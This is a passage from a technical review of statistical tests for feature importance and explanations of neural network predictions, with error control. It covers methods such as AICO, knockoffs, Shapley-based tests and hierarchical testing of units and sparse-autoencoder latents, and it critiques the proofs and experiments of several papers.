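In simulations with 5,000 samples and ten independent features, nine relevant and one null, the test wrongly identified the null feature as relevant in 5.9% of runs with a linear signal and 4.7% with a nonlinear one, close to the nominal 5%. With the nonlinear signal, it detected each relevant feature in at least 96% of runs. An earlier test for neural networks took four to five times as long and detected one of the relevant features in only 2.4% of runs.

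The theory is weaker than these results suggest. Singh and colleagues derive a normal distribution for the estimate under the null, but its variance is zero by the argument above. Splitting the data into training and test sets does not fix this, because they score both models on the same test samples. The theorem also requires the number of weights to be much smaller than √n/log n, which is about 8 for 5,000 samples, ignoring constants. Their network has about 3,000 weights. Good error control for one independent null feature is limited evidence that the test controls error in harder cases.

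### Masking the feature in a fixed model

AICO, short for "add-in covariates", trains nothing beyond the original model. For each feature it works as follows.

1. Choose a reference value from the training data. For a continuous feature this is the mean, and for a discrete one it is the most common value other than the actual one, so a yes/no feature switches to its opposite.
2. For each test sample, compute the effect Δᵢ, the model's loss with the feature masked minus its loss on the original input.
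3. Count the test samples with Δᵢ > 0 and compare the count with the number of heads in N fair coin tosses, where N is the number of test samples.

The null hypothesis is that the median effect is at most zero, meaning that masking the feature makes the prediction worse on at most half of all inputs. If the median is exactly zero, each effect is positive with probability 1/2, so the number of positive effects follows a binomial distribution exactly for any N. The test assumes only that the test samples are independent and that the effects have a continuous distribution with a unique median. It does not require a model of the features or an accurate predictor.

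Suppose 15 of 20 effects are positive. Twenty fair coin tosses give at least 15 heads with probability 0.0207, which is the ordinary p-value, and at least 16 heads with probability 0.0059. Because the count is a whole number, a test based on the ordinary p-value usually has a false positive rate slightly below its nominal level. AICO corrects this by drawing the p-value at random between 0.0059 and 0.0207. In this example, AICO always rejects at the 5% level and rejects with probability 28% at the 1% level. Giesecke and colleagues suggest reporting the two endpoints when no decision is needed.

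The sorted effects also give a confidence interval for the median. With 20 samples, the interval from the sixth-smallest to the sixth-largest effect contains the true median with probability 95.9%. A randomized one-sided version has exactly the chosen coverage.

The median makes the test robust to extreme losses, but the test can miss features that matter on only a few inputs. If a latent fires on 5% of texts and the reference value is zero, masking it changes nothing on the other 95%. The median effect is then zero, and the test has essentially no power even if the latent is indispensable on the texts where it fires.

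### Simulations, and the choice of reference value

Giesecke and colleagues simulated a response that depends on 12 of 19 features and compared four tests over 1,000 runs, each with 10,000 training and 5,000 test samples. All four tests detected every relevant feature in every run. At the 5% level, AICO falsely identified the seven unrelated features as relevant in 1.7% of cases, the holdout randomization test in 5.1%, the conditional permutation test (a relative of the conditional randomization test) in 6.4%, and LOCO in 10.3%.

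AICO's rate is low because a trained network usually gives a useless feature some small weight. Masking the feature removes the resulting error and slightly improves most predictions, so the median effect is below zero, where the test rejects less often than its nominal level. The holdout test has a different null, and its 5.1% is what a valid test at this level should give, so AICO's lower rate does not mean it is better calibrated.

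They also included knockoffs at a target FDR of 5%. Knockoff+ can't select anything from 19 features at this target, so their knockoff results must come from the version that doesn't control the FDR.

Masking can also create unrealistic inputs. Two of the useless features had a correlation of 0.85, so setting one to its mean while the other kept its value produced combinations that were rare in training. Over 2,000 runs with much larger samples, AICO rejected these two in 5.9% of runs, compared with at most 0.1% for the other five. Giesecke and colleagues then replaced the mean with a regression prediction from the other features and averaged three networks, which reduced rejections for the pair to at most one in 2,000 runs. But fitting a regression for each feature makes AICO less simple.

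The reference value also determines how large an effect looks. One relevant feature is binary with a coefficient of 5. Flipping it moves the prediction by 5, which gives a median rise in squared error of 25, the highest score of any feature. Setting it to its mean of 0.5 would move the prediction by only 2.5 and reduce the median to about 6, below that of at least three other features.

An alternative version masks all the features and then restores one to measure what that feature contributes alone. In the regression task, two of the relevant features affect the response only through their product. This version never detected either of them, because holding one at its mean of zero makes the product zero whatever the value of the other.

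### Credit cards and mortgages

Giesecke and colleagues used data on 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan to test which of 23 features help an ensemble of boosted trees predict default. With 7,500 test samples and a level of 1%, AICO selected nine: repayment status in each of the last six months, marital status, sex and age. Their median effects ranged from 0.15 for the latest repayment status to 0.0004 for age. The p-value for age was about 2 in a billion despite its small effect, which shows why p-values should be reported with effect sizes.

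The amount of the latest payment had a median effect of −0.012, so masking it improved most predictions. The feature may still be useful. Most people don't default, and a feature that slightly worsens predictions for them can lower the average loss if it greatly improves predictions for the minority who do.

A second application predicts the monthly status of 117,523 mortgages near Los Angeles. Monthly observations of the same loan are dependent, so the test averages the effect over each loan's months. Of 28 variables, 17 were significant at the 1% level. The current state of the loan had the largest median effect, 0.56, followed by the national mortgage rate at 0.006.

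The p-value for the mortgage rate, about 10⁻⁶⁵, is hard to take literally. Its calculation assumes that nearly 47,000 loans are independent, but the national rate is the same for all loans in a given month. If the model predicts well or badly in a few unusual years, it does so for thousands of loans at once. The number of independent observations for this variable is probably closer to the number of distinct interest-rate episodes than to the number of loans.

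### When correlated features share the credit

Refitting the model without a feature gives zero importance to each of two exact copies and almost none to near-copies. This is sensible for choosing which features to collect, but not for learning which ones carry the signal. Du and colleagues propose disentangled feature importance (DFI) for the second purpose.

DFI first pairs the features X with a vector Z of independent standard normal coordinates. It uses optimal transport, which keeps the average squared distance between X and Z small, with a smoothing penalty that makes the pairing random and unique. It then measures the importance of each Zⱼ for predicting Y, just as LOCO would. Because the coordinates are independent, none can replace another, and redrawing one is trivial. Finally, it assigns this importance back to the original features:

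importance of Xₗ = Σⱼ E[Var(η(Z) | Z₋ⱼ) × (∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ)²],

where η(z) is the mean of Y given Z = z and Sₗ(z) is the mean of Xₗ given Z = z. A feature receives credit from each important coordinate according to how strongly it varies with that coordinate.

Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal, each with variance 1. The table lists the importance of X₁ first and X₂ second. The masking column shows the mean rise in squared error for the model f(x) = x₁, and the DFI column leaves out the smoothing penalty.

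| Correlation | Refitting | Masking | DFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.875, 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.19, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.595, 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 0.02, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When two features are exact copies, refitting therefore assigns no importance to either, masking assigns it only to the one the model uses, and DFI splits it equally. If the model were (x₁ + x₂)/2, masking would assign each copy an importance of 0.25. In Giesecke and colleagues' simulation with perfectly correlated features, AICO selected both.

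The choice of Z also affects the DFI scores for exact copies. When Du and colleagues set Z₁ equal to the shared value and make Z₂ unrelated to it, each copy receives an importance of 1 instead of 0.5. They accept this dependence and treat the transport cost, the distribution of Z and the smoothing strength as parts of the definition that a researcher has to report.

Features can mask each other's importance even when they are uncorrelated. If X₂ is symmetric around zero, X₁ = X₂² and Y = X₁ + noise, the two features have no linear correlation, so a correlation matrix would not show that they are dependent. Refitting nevertheless gives both an importance of zero, because X₂ determines X₁, and X₂ adds only its sign to what X₁ provides, which doesn't help to predict Y. DFI gives both a positive score.

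DFI does not test the conditional null. At a correlation of 0.9, X₂ has a score of 0.405 even though it adds nothing once X₁ is known, so selecting it would be a false discovery under that null. Du and colleagues say that a large score is not a reason to keep a feature in a minimal set.

They prove that the estimated scores are asymptotically normal if the estimates of the regression, the transport and the sensitivities ∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ all converge faster than n^(−1/4). The errors in these estimates then affect the scores only through their squares and products. A score of zero is still degenerate, because redrawing a coordinate that doesn't affect η changes nothing.

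Chen, Guo and Du introduced a flow-based successor, FDFI, in 2026. A flow is an invertible network that can turn features with a complicated distribution into independent normal coordinates. These coordinates aren't unique, because rotating a vector of independent standard normals gives another such vector. With a correlation of 0.9, for example, taking Z₁ = X₁ would give scores of 1 and 0.81 instead of 0.595 and 0.405. The scores therefore depend on which of the possible maps the flow learns.

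### From importance tests to a list

None of these methods controls the FDR by itself. AICO, LOCO and the lazy-training test supply a p-value for each feature, and DFI supplies scores with approximate standard errors, so the researcher must still apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) or another correction. Singh and colleagues tested 15,837 genes for an association with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment in 521 people, but they only ranked the p-values and listed the ten smallest, so their list has no error guarantee. They also tested each gene alongside age, sex, education and one known genetic risk factor, but not the other genes, so a gene could appear on the list only because it is correlated with a relevant one.

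AICO's p-values are well suited to strict cut-offs because they don't rely on a normal approximation. The sign test can reach a p-value of 3 in a million with only 19 samples if all the effects are positive. As with the randomization tests, the p-values are dependent, so the BH guarantee may not apply. However, all nine features in the credit data also pass Bonferroni at the 1% level.

The choice of correction can change which features are selected. Among the 4,029 unmarried cardholders in the test data, education had a p-value of about 0.013. Bonferroni at 5% would exclude it, because the cut-off is 0.05/22, or 0.0023. BH at the same level would include it, because eight other features have tiny p-values and the cut-off for the ninth smallest is 9 × 0.05/22, or 0.020. Neither correction accounts for also running the test on married cardholders, where education was not significant.

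## Error control for the explanation of a single prediction

AICO and the other methods above test which features matter across a population of inputs. A patient with a worrying risk score, however, wants to know which parts of their own input produced that score. In this section, the response is the model's output f(x), and the model f and the input x are both fixed, except in the test for salient regions near the end.

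### What a p-value can mean for one input

If f and x are fixed, f(x) is a single number with no sampling distribution, so a p-value requires another source of randomness. Most methods create this randomness by redrawing part of the input.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 90% probability of being favourable. A researcher replaces one word 999 times with plausible alternatives, and three of the replacements give a probability of at least 90%. The p-value is (1 + 3)/1,000, or 0.004, so the actual word raises the output more than nearly all of its alternatives do. But 0.004 is an error probability only under the null hypothesis that the actual word came from the same distribution as the replacements. This probability is over new draws of the word, with the rest of the review unchanged.

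### Replacing parts of the input

The interpretability randomization test of Burns and colleagues extends this calculation to many parts of an input, such as words or image patches. For each part, it draws replacements from a distribution Q given the rest of the input, and compares a statistic of the output, such as the output itself, before and after each replacement. These comparisons give a p-value for each part, and the test applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to all the p-values.

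Q has to produce plausible inputs, but it must not be the true distribution of the part given the rest. If it were, the actual part would be another draw from Q. The null would then be true for every part of every input, and any selection would be a false discovery. In the paper's simulations with independent features, each feature comes from a normal distribution with mean 4 in 30% of cases and mean 0 otherwise, while the replacements always have mean 0. The test is meant to detect features drawn with mean 4 that also affect the output.

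Thousands of replacements per part take too long with large generative models, so Burns and colleagues also propose the one-shot feature test. It draws one replacement per part, subtracts the new statistic from the original one, and applies the knockoff+ threshold to the differences.

They state that this controls the FDR if the features are independent, but the proof requires independent differences, and all the differences for one input share the same original output. For example, if the output is the XOR of 20 fair coins (1 when an odd number of coins are 1) and the replacements are also drawn from fair coins, every coin is null. When the output is 1, each replacement lowers it to 0 half the time and never raises it, so about ten differences are positive and none are negative. At a target of 20%, the test selects all the positive ones. The output is 1 for half of all inputs, so the FDR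 is almost 50%.

The method performed better in the simulations. One model has 100 features that affect the output only in pairs, when both features in a pair are at least 3 in absolute value. The other is a neural network with 25 features. The target FDR is 20%, and each cell gives the FDR and then the power of the one-sided test.

| Features | Model | Randomization test | One-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
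| Independent | pairs | 0.2%, 39% | 0.6%, 84% |
| Independent | network | 13.9%, 98% | 21.2%, 96% |
| Correlated | pairs | 0%, 0% | 7.3%, 2.5% |
| Correlated | network | 12.9%, 72% | 14.2%, 61% |

The randomization test used only 100 replacements, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/101. With that minimum and 100 features, BH selects either no features or at least five. This may explain some of the lost power, because only about eight features matter on a typical input of the pair model when the features are independent.

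### Images and film reviews

Burns and colleagues applied the one-shot test to an image classifier, using an inpainting model to fill each removed patch with plausible background. On 50 photographs, at a target FDR of 20%, the test selected 72 of 222 patches chosen by hand and 50 of 169 chosen automatically. At this target, Knockoff+ selects either no patches or at least five, and the average photograph had only three or four, so the researchers pooled the patches from all the photographs. Any FDR bound would therefore apply to the pooled list, and the errors could be concentrated in a few explanations.

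For several independent inputs with at most N parts each, the paper proves only that the FDR is at most N times the target. At least one photograph had five or more hand-chosen patches, so this bound is at least 100%.

The selections also depended on details of the patches and their replacements. Burns and colleagues moved the automatically chosen boxes by one pixel in each horizontal and vertical direction and compared the resulting lists of selected patches. Of the patches that appeared on at least one of two lists, an average of 75% appeared on both. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 97% to 5%. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 81%, and the test selected the sky too. The inpainted sky looked unrealistic, so the replacement itself probably caused the drop.

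For text, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to classify film reviews. A second BERT model supplied the replacements. They tested 95,518 words and word fragments in 1,000 reviews at a target of 15%, and selected about 4% of them, including "terrible", "pleased" and "disappointed". The classifier wrongly labelled one favourable review as negative. The words selected in that review included "disappointed" and "destroyed", which helps explain the mistake, but also "You" and "though". Nobody knows which of these selections are false.

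BERT is trained to approximate the true distribution of a word given its context, which is the one distribution that Q should not match. The test probably found so many words because BERT's replacements were blander than the words reviewers chose. With a better language model, the test could find fewer words for the same classifier.

### Shapley values and conditional tests

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects Shapley values to a similar test. For a feature j and a subset C of the other features, it averages the model's output with the features in C kept at their actual values and the rest drawn from their distribution given C. It then repeats this with j also kept. The contribution γ of j given C is the difference between the two averages, and the Shapley value φ is a weighted average of γ over all subsets C.

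SHAP-XRT tests the null hypothesis that the two distributions of outputs are the same, rather than only comparing their averages. It computes a statistic, such as the mean, from L outputs with j kept, and compares it with the same statistic from each of K sets of L outputs without j. Its rank gives a p-value, as in the randomization test above. If C contains all the other features, keeping j as well leaves the original input, and the test becomes that of Burns and colleagues.

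This p-value is valid for any K and L if the conditional distributions are correct, but the researcher simulates both samples and can make L as large as they like. As L grows, a test based on the mean gives p = 1/(K + 1) whenever γ is positive, even if γ is 0.0001, so a small p-value may reflect only a long simulation. Longer simulations don't correct errors in the conditional distributions, and they make rejections caused by those errors more likely. Requiring a minimum effect size would help, as it does for populations.

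For L = 1 and outputs between 0 and 1, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value is at most

1 − γK/(K + 1).

With many draws, a contribution γ above 0.95 therefore guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05. If γ is negative, the expected p-value is at least (1 + Kγ²)/(K + 1), so a contribution below −0.22 guarantees an expected p-value above 0.05. Between these values, γ alone doesn't determine whether the expected p-value is above or below 0.05.

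The paper also gives a test of whether feature j has an effect given at least one subset. Twice the weighted average of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for this test, and its expected value is at most 2(1 − φK/(K + 1)), where φ is the feature's Shapley value. This bound falls to 0.05 only if the Shapley value is at least 0.975. In the paper's example of a clinical prediction, the Shapley values are 0.30 for age, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.35 for weight and 0.20 for height. The bound is above 1 for all four, so it provides no evidence that any of them matters, though the actual tests might still reject.

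In an experiment on microscope images of blood, a network detects infected cells, and the features are the four quadrants of the image. When only one quadrant contains an infected cell, its Shapley value is about 1 and all eight of its tests reject. When two quadrants contain one, each has a Shapley value of about 0.5, because either cell is enough for a positive prediction. For one of these quadrants, Teneggi and colleagues report that half of the tests reject, namely those in which the other infected quadrant is hidden. The bound for a Shapley value of 0.5 is about 1, so the bound misses an effect that the separate tests detect easily.

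The experiment replaces hidden quadrants with a fixed average image instead of random draws. This leaves nothing random in the tests, so the experiment illustrates the bounds but can't show whether the error rate is right.

### Betting on named concepts

Individual pixels mean little to a radiologist, who may want to know whether a model's output depends on the size of a nodule. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test the importance of concepts that the user names. An encoder turns the image into a vector h, called an embedding, and a classifier computes the output from h. Each concept also has a vector, which can come from a model trained on images and text together. The inner product of this vector and h measures how much of the concept the image contains.

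The user chooses a concept j and a set S of other concepts. The null hypothesis is that, once the scores for S are fixed, also fixing the score for j at its observed value doesn't change the distribution of the classifier's output. The test is a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1.

1. Draw one embedding that matches the image's scores for S and j, and another that matches only its scores for S.
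2. Run the classifier on both, and use a function learned from earlier rounds to compute a payoff κ between −1 and 1. If the two outputs are swapped, κ changes sign.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction staked, chosen before the round.
4. Reject the null if the wealth reaches 1/α.

Under the null, the average payoff is zero and the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the researcher can check it after every round. With v = 0.5 and a constant payoff of 0.4, the wealth would pass 20 in round 17. With a payoff of 0.1, it would pass 20 in round 62. Teneggi and Sulam therefore rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject, though they have no guarantees about these rejection times yet.

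The correction across m concepts treats each concept's wealth as an e-value. With 20 concepts and a target false discovery rate of 5%, the first concept selected must reach a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200, the third about 133, and so on. This rule is stricter than e-BH, which would select five concepts with a wealth of 80 each even if none had reached 400.

The proof also has a gap, because the algorithm counts wealth that a concept has since lost. Suppose one concept reaches 400 in round 50, and another reached 200 in round 10 but has since fallen to 3. The algorithm selects both. Wealth is an e-value only at a time chosen without knowledge of later rounds, and in round 10 nobody could have known that 200 would be enough. Applying e-BH to every concept's wealth in a single round, fixed in advance, would restore the guarantee.

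The test also requires the distribution of embeddings given a few concept scores, which researchers have to estimate for real images. If errors in this estimate make the average payoff positive when the null is true, the test will eventually reject the null if betting continues. The simulations avoid this problem because they use known distributions. In one simulation, a related test for dependence across a population rejected a true null in fewer than 5 of 100 repetitions.

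### Salient regions

A saliency map may highlight a region because the network responded to unusual noise there. Testing that region as if the researcher had chosen it in advance therefore leads to false positives.

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for this choice. They assume that the image is an unknown signal plus independent normal noise with the same known variance at every pixel. A reference image, such as a brain scan from a healthy person, has its own signal and the same kind of noise. One version of the null hypothesis is that the average signal in the highlighted region is the same in both images.

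The method is a form of selective inference, which computes a p-value only over data sets that would have led to the same choice. It varies the difference z between the two regional averages while holding everything else fixed, and finds every value of z for which the network would highlight the same region. Under the null, z follows a normal distribution truncated to these values.

Suppose z has a standard deviation of 1, the network highlights this region only when z is at least 2, and the observed value is 2.5. The ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.012. The selective p-value is the probability of exceeding 2.5 given that z is at least 2, which is 0.0062/0.0228, or 0.27.

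The selective test has exactly the chosen error rate if the noise model is right, while the ordinary test's error rate can be many times higher. For example, suppose a network always highlights the brightest of 100 equal patches in the first image, and the two images differ only by their independent noise. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level then rejects about 56% of the time. In one of Miwa and colleagues' examples, a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

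The false positive rate depends heavily on the noise assumption. If the noise in a region of 100 pixels had a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, a two-sided test at the 5% level that assumed independence would reject a true null about 42% of the time, even for a region chosen in advance. The null may also be false where there is no tumour, because healthy people's brains differ.

A rejection means that the two images differ in the highlighted region. It doesn't show that the model's output depends on that region, because the test uses the network only to select the region. A network with random weights would give equally valid p-values.

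Miwa and colleagues also criticize Burns and colleagues for using patches that an expert or object detector had chosen from the image itself. The objection is fair because a detector picks a box that contains an object, so the contents are unlikely to resemble background drawn from Q, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

### What additive attributions cannot reveal

Many attribution methods are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. Many are also *linear*, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that methods with both properties, including Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input, if the class of possible models is rich enough.

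A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the model is t, 2t − t² or 3t − 2t². Each model's output rises from 0 to 1 between baseline and input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in all three. But a small increase in the feature above 1 raises the output of t, hardly changes that of 2t − t², and lowers that of 3t − 2t². A rule that uses only the score must treat all three alike. If it reports "the output rises" with probability 0.6, it is right about t with probability 0.6 and wrong about 3t − 2t² with the same probability.

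The theorem limits what anyone can infer from attribution scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, describe it as showing that a large positive score may not establish that a feature is important. This is more accurate than the summary by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. That summary is misleading because Shapley values are both complete and linear.

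The paper's results suggest that scores are more informative when the model is nearly linear. In that case, an attribution is close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline if it is complete and linear, gives zero to features that never affect the output, and doesn't change abruptly with the model. The three models above differ near the input only because two of them curve.

Tests can avoid the impossibility result because they run the model on changed inputs instead of inferring its behaviour from a score, but the replacement value has to match the question. To learn what a small increase does, a researcher can make small increases and record the outputs. Replacing the feature with its baseline value would lower the output from 1 to 0 in all three models and would not show the effect of small increases.

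### Passages in a prompt

Passages in a language model's prompt are easier to test in one respect, because the model usually samples its answers and so its output is random even when the prompt is fixed. A researcher can sample 100 answers with a passage and 100 without it, then count how many in each group make a particular claim. Shuffling the answers between the groups gives a valid p-value at any sample size, without a model of plausible replacements for the passage.

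With 20 passages and a target FDR of 10%, BH requires a p-value of at most 0.005 to select just one passage, and getting a p-value that small takes at least 199 shuffles. If the researcher samples new answers for both groups in every test, 4,000 in all, the p-values are independent and the BH bound holds as proved. Reusing the same 100 answers from the full prompt in every test would reduce the total to 2,100 but make the p-values dependent.

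The FDR bound then applies to this one prompt, over repeated sampling of answers. But if two passages contain the same fact, deleting only one of them may not change the answers, and the test could miss both. As before, the researcher needs to choose a minimum effect size.

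## Testing latents against labels and outputs

The tests described so far work on any list of candidate features, including the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Y is again an outside label or measurement, except in the last part of this section, where it is a language model's output.

### What makes latents hard to test

In the usual designs, a latent's activation is never negative and is exactly zero on most texts. Nonzero activations are sometimes many times their typical size, so a few texts can dominate a correlation or a regression coefficient.

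Some latents, called dead latents, never fire, and others fire too rarely to provide much evidence, however closely they track the label. Suppose half of all texts have a favourable label and a latent fires on m texts. If the latent is unrelated to the label, all m texts are favourable with probability of about 2⁻ᵐ, so a one-sided permutation test cannot return a smaller p-value than that. A latent that fires on fewer than 19 texts therefore cannot reach the p-value of 3 in a million needed for a lone discovery among 32,768 latents.

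Many latents also overlap. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several that respond to versions of the same concept. If these fire on nearly the same texts, the conditional null is almost true for each. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on some texts because a more specific one fires instead. A latent for unfavourable words may stay at zero on "terrible" because another latent responds to that word alone. The general latent then appears less closely related to the label than the concept it seems to represent is.

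There are usually fewer labelled texts than latents, so the sample covariance matrix has no inverse and an unpenalized regression can fit any labels perfectly. More texts would only partly help. The 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M are computed from an activation vector with only 512 coordinates, so the other latents may nearly determine any given one.

Tokens from the same text are not independent samples, so counting tokens instead of texts overstates the amount of data. Suppose 1,000 reviews have 100 tokens each, and a null latent's activations at any two tokens of a review have a correlation of 0.1. Since all the tokens of a review share one label, the estimated covariance between latent and label has 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times the variance it would have with 100,000 independent tokens. A test that treats the tokens as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of 3.3 and,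 at the 5% level, rejects the true null about 55% of the time.

The remedy is to treat each text as one sample and reduce it to one number per latent, such as the latent's average or largest activation. However, the largest activation tends to increase with text length. If a latent fires on 2% of tokens at random, it fires at least once in 18% of 10-token texts but in 64% of 50-token texts. Differences in text length therefore make the largest activations of many latents rise and fall together, and a null latent may appear to track the label only because favourable reviews are longer.

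### Knockoffs for the latents of Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar recorded the latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M for 4,096 labelled samples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. The analysis then had four steps.

1. Rank the 32,768 latents by average absolute activation and keep the top 512.
2. Estimate their covariance matrix, add 0.002 to its diagonal for stability, and draw equi-correlated normal knockoffs.
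3. Fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the latents and their knockoffs, 1,024 columns in all, to get the Wⱼ.
4. Apply the knockoff+ threshold at q = 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. These numbers imply that, barring ties, exactly 11 statistics were at or below −0.158. If N is the number of such statistics, the rule requires (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1, so N was at most 11. N was also at least 11, because the rule uses the smallest threshold that qualifies, and if N had been 10 or less, the next smaller value of |W| would have qualified too, whatever its sign.

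A split of 129 to 11 is far too uneven to come from fair coin tosses. Either many of these latents carry information about sentiment, or the knockoffs were poor controls that made the originals look better. The threshold cannot distinguish these explanations, so the result depends on the quality of the knockoffs.

Enkhbayar writes that the method makes no assumption of normality, although the abstract mentions a "Gaussian surrogate" for the latents. The surrogate matches the latents poorly. Latent 26371, the third on the list, fires on 5.2% of the samples and has an average activation of 0.161. A normal variable with the same mean and variance would be negative at least 40% of the time. The knockoff is a weighted mix of real latents plus normal noise, so it is almost never exactly zero, whereas the latent is zero on 95% of the samples. The latent and its knockoff are therefore easy to tell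 apart, so the robustness bound for estimated distributions gives no protection here.

The selection could still be sound, since normal knockoffs worked well for binary features in the simulations by Fan and colleagues. But their theorems do not cover penalized logistic regression or rule out problems from a common factor such as text length. Enkhbayar does not say how each sample's token activations were combined into one number, so it is hard to judge how much length matters.

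A semi-synthetic check, with real latents and simulated labels, would help settle this, but Enkhbayar doesn't report one. Enkhbayar also used only one random seed, so another draw of the knockoffs might have given a noticeably different list.

Keeping only 512 latents also changes the hypothesis, even though the ranking did not use the labels and so did not favour latents that happened to fit them. The conditional null is now that a latent adds no information beyond the other 511, instead of the other 32,767. Suppose a rare latent responds to "terrible" and a common one responds to strong adjectives in general. If the rare latent is dropped, the common one may be a correct discovery among the 512 even though it would be null in the full set. Dropping near-duplicates has the same effect, which may be useful because each would otherwise add little to the others and be hard to detect.

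The paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares the selected latents with the rest, and the selected latents are by definition those with the largest W. Their average W is 5.4 times the average |W| of the rest, and Enkhbayar treats a ratio of 2 or 3 as the usual sign of a meaningful signal. If all 512 statistics were pure normal noise, cutting them at the same point would still give a ratio of about 2. The paper also reports a standardized difference of 1.79 between the two groups, but pure noise would give about 2.7 by the same formula.

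The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the data used to fit it. One passage reports this accuracy for a model with only the selected latents, another for the model with all 512 latents and their knockoffs. The difference matters because a linear classifier with more columns can fit more noise. Without a penalty, a least-squares classifier with 1,024 independent columns gets about 72% of 4,096 coin-toss labels right, compared with about 57% for one with 129 columns. The actual penalty must have been weak, since the one in the printed formula would have set the coefficients of the top latents to zero.

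Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the active latents encode sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure is unsupported, because a latent that misses the threshold may still be relevant, especially if it has near-duplicates. The paper also describes latents with strongly negative W as misleading patterns, but a null latent's W is as likely to be negative as positive.

Even with perfect knockoffs, the list would contain latents selected for their association with human sentiment labels. Pythia-70M was not asked to classify the reviews, so the study does not show that the model uses any of these latents.

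### Testing clusters from the top of a tree

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* deals with near-duplicates by testing groups first. Its procedure, CUTTIE, tests a network's ordinary units instead of SAE latents and controls the FWER. It needs separate samples for training the network, building a tree of units and computing p-values.

The root of the tree is a whole layer, and each branch divides a cluster into two until only single units remain. Units with strongly correlated scores stay together until near the bottom. Starting at the root, the procedure tests each cluster C given the rest of the layer, using the residual products of Shah and Peters. It moves on to the two parts of a cluster only after rejecting the null for the whole. With M units in the layer, the adjusted p-value is

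p_C × M/|C|, capped at 1,

and the procedure rejects if this is at most α. For a layer of 128 units and α = 0.05, the root needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of 16 needs 0.00625 and a single unit needs 0.0004.

The procedure makes any false rejection with probability at most α. If it rejects a null cluster, it must have rejected the highest null cluster on that path, because it rejects a cluster only after rejecting every cluster above it. These highest null clusters have no units in common, so their sizes add up to at most M. Each is falsely rejected with probability at most α|C|/M, and these probabilities add up to at most α. This holds however the p-values depend on one another, as long as each is valid and the tree was fixed in advance.

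The simulations use a layer of 32 units, each of which detects one short DNA sequence. Sixteen of these sequences affect the response. The network's output depends on eight of them, plus eight others that don't affect the response. Over 200 repetitions per setting, the FWER stayed close to 5% in every scenario, and in the simplest one, power approached 100% with 2,000 samples or more. Tests on activations found all 16 informative units, whereas tests on relevance scores found only the eight that the network also used.

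Simpler methods did much worse. The units with the largest average scores included a wrong one in nearly every repetition. Testing each unit without conditioning on the others gave an FWER approaching 100% when useless units were correlated with informative ones. In another scenario, where informative units came in pairs with a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE found nearly every pair even with 200 samples, while testing single units conditionally took at least 2,000.

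In the real application, CUTTIE tested units in a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in 12 cell types of zebrafish embryos. It selected 112 of 352 units across five layers, with an FWER of at most 2.5% if the assumptions hold. Several selected units in the first layer respond to known binding sites of proteins active in the matching cell type, such as GATA2 in the endoderm. This agreement is encouraging because the network received no information about binding sites.

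Two details weaken the guarantee. The 18,000 test sequences came from chromosomes that the researchers had also used to choose the best version of the network, so the test sample was not fully independent of the network. Some sequences may also be neighbours from the same accessible region, which would make them dependent on each other, like tokens from one text.

Much of this would also apply to latents. The procedure needs no model of their joint distribution and has no minimum list size. A cluster of split latents can pass the test even if none of its latents passes individually. For future work, the paper suggests testing directions in activation space and controlling the FDR.

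The main obstacle is the number of latents. If only one of 32,768 latents is to be selected, its p-value must be as small as Bonferroni would require, and the normal approximation is poor that far into the tail for latents that rarely fire. Each test also requires regressing every latent in a cluster on all the latents outside it, with far fewer texts than latents.

Absorption is also a problem for the tree. Two latents that each fire on 1% of the texts, with no overlap, have a correlation of only −0.01, so clustering by correlation would not put a general latent next to the one that replaces it. Clustering by decoder direction might put them together, and it would not need a separate sample because the directions are fixed once the autoencoder is trained.

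### Selecting latents and testing them on new texts

Researchers often shorten the list by keeping the latents that best predict the label. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), for example, keeps the 16 to 256 latents whose average activations differ most between two classes, then ranks them by their coefficients in a penalized logistic regression. Testing only these latents on the same labels would be circular, because the labels were already used to choose them. If 16 latents are kept, testing them on new texts with a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/16 limits the chance of any false discovery to 5%, with no correction for the discarded latents.

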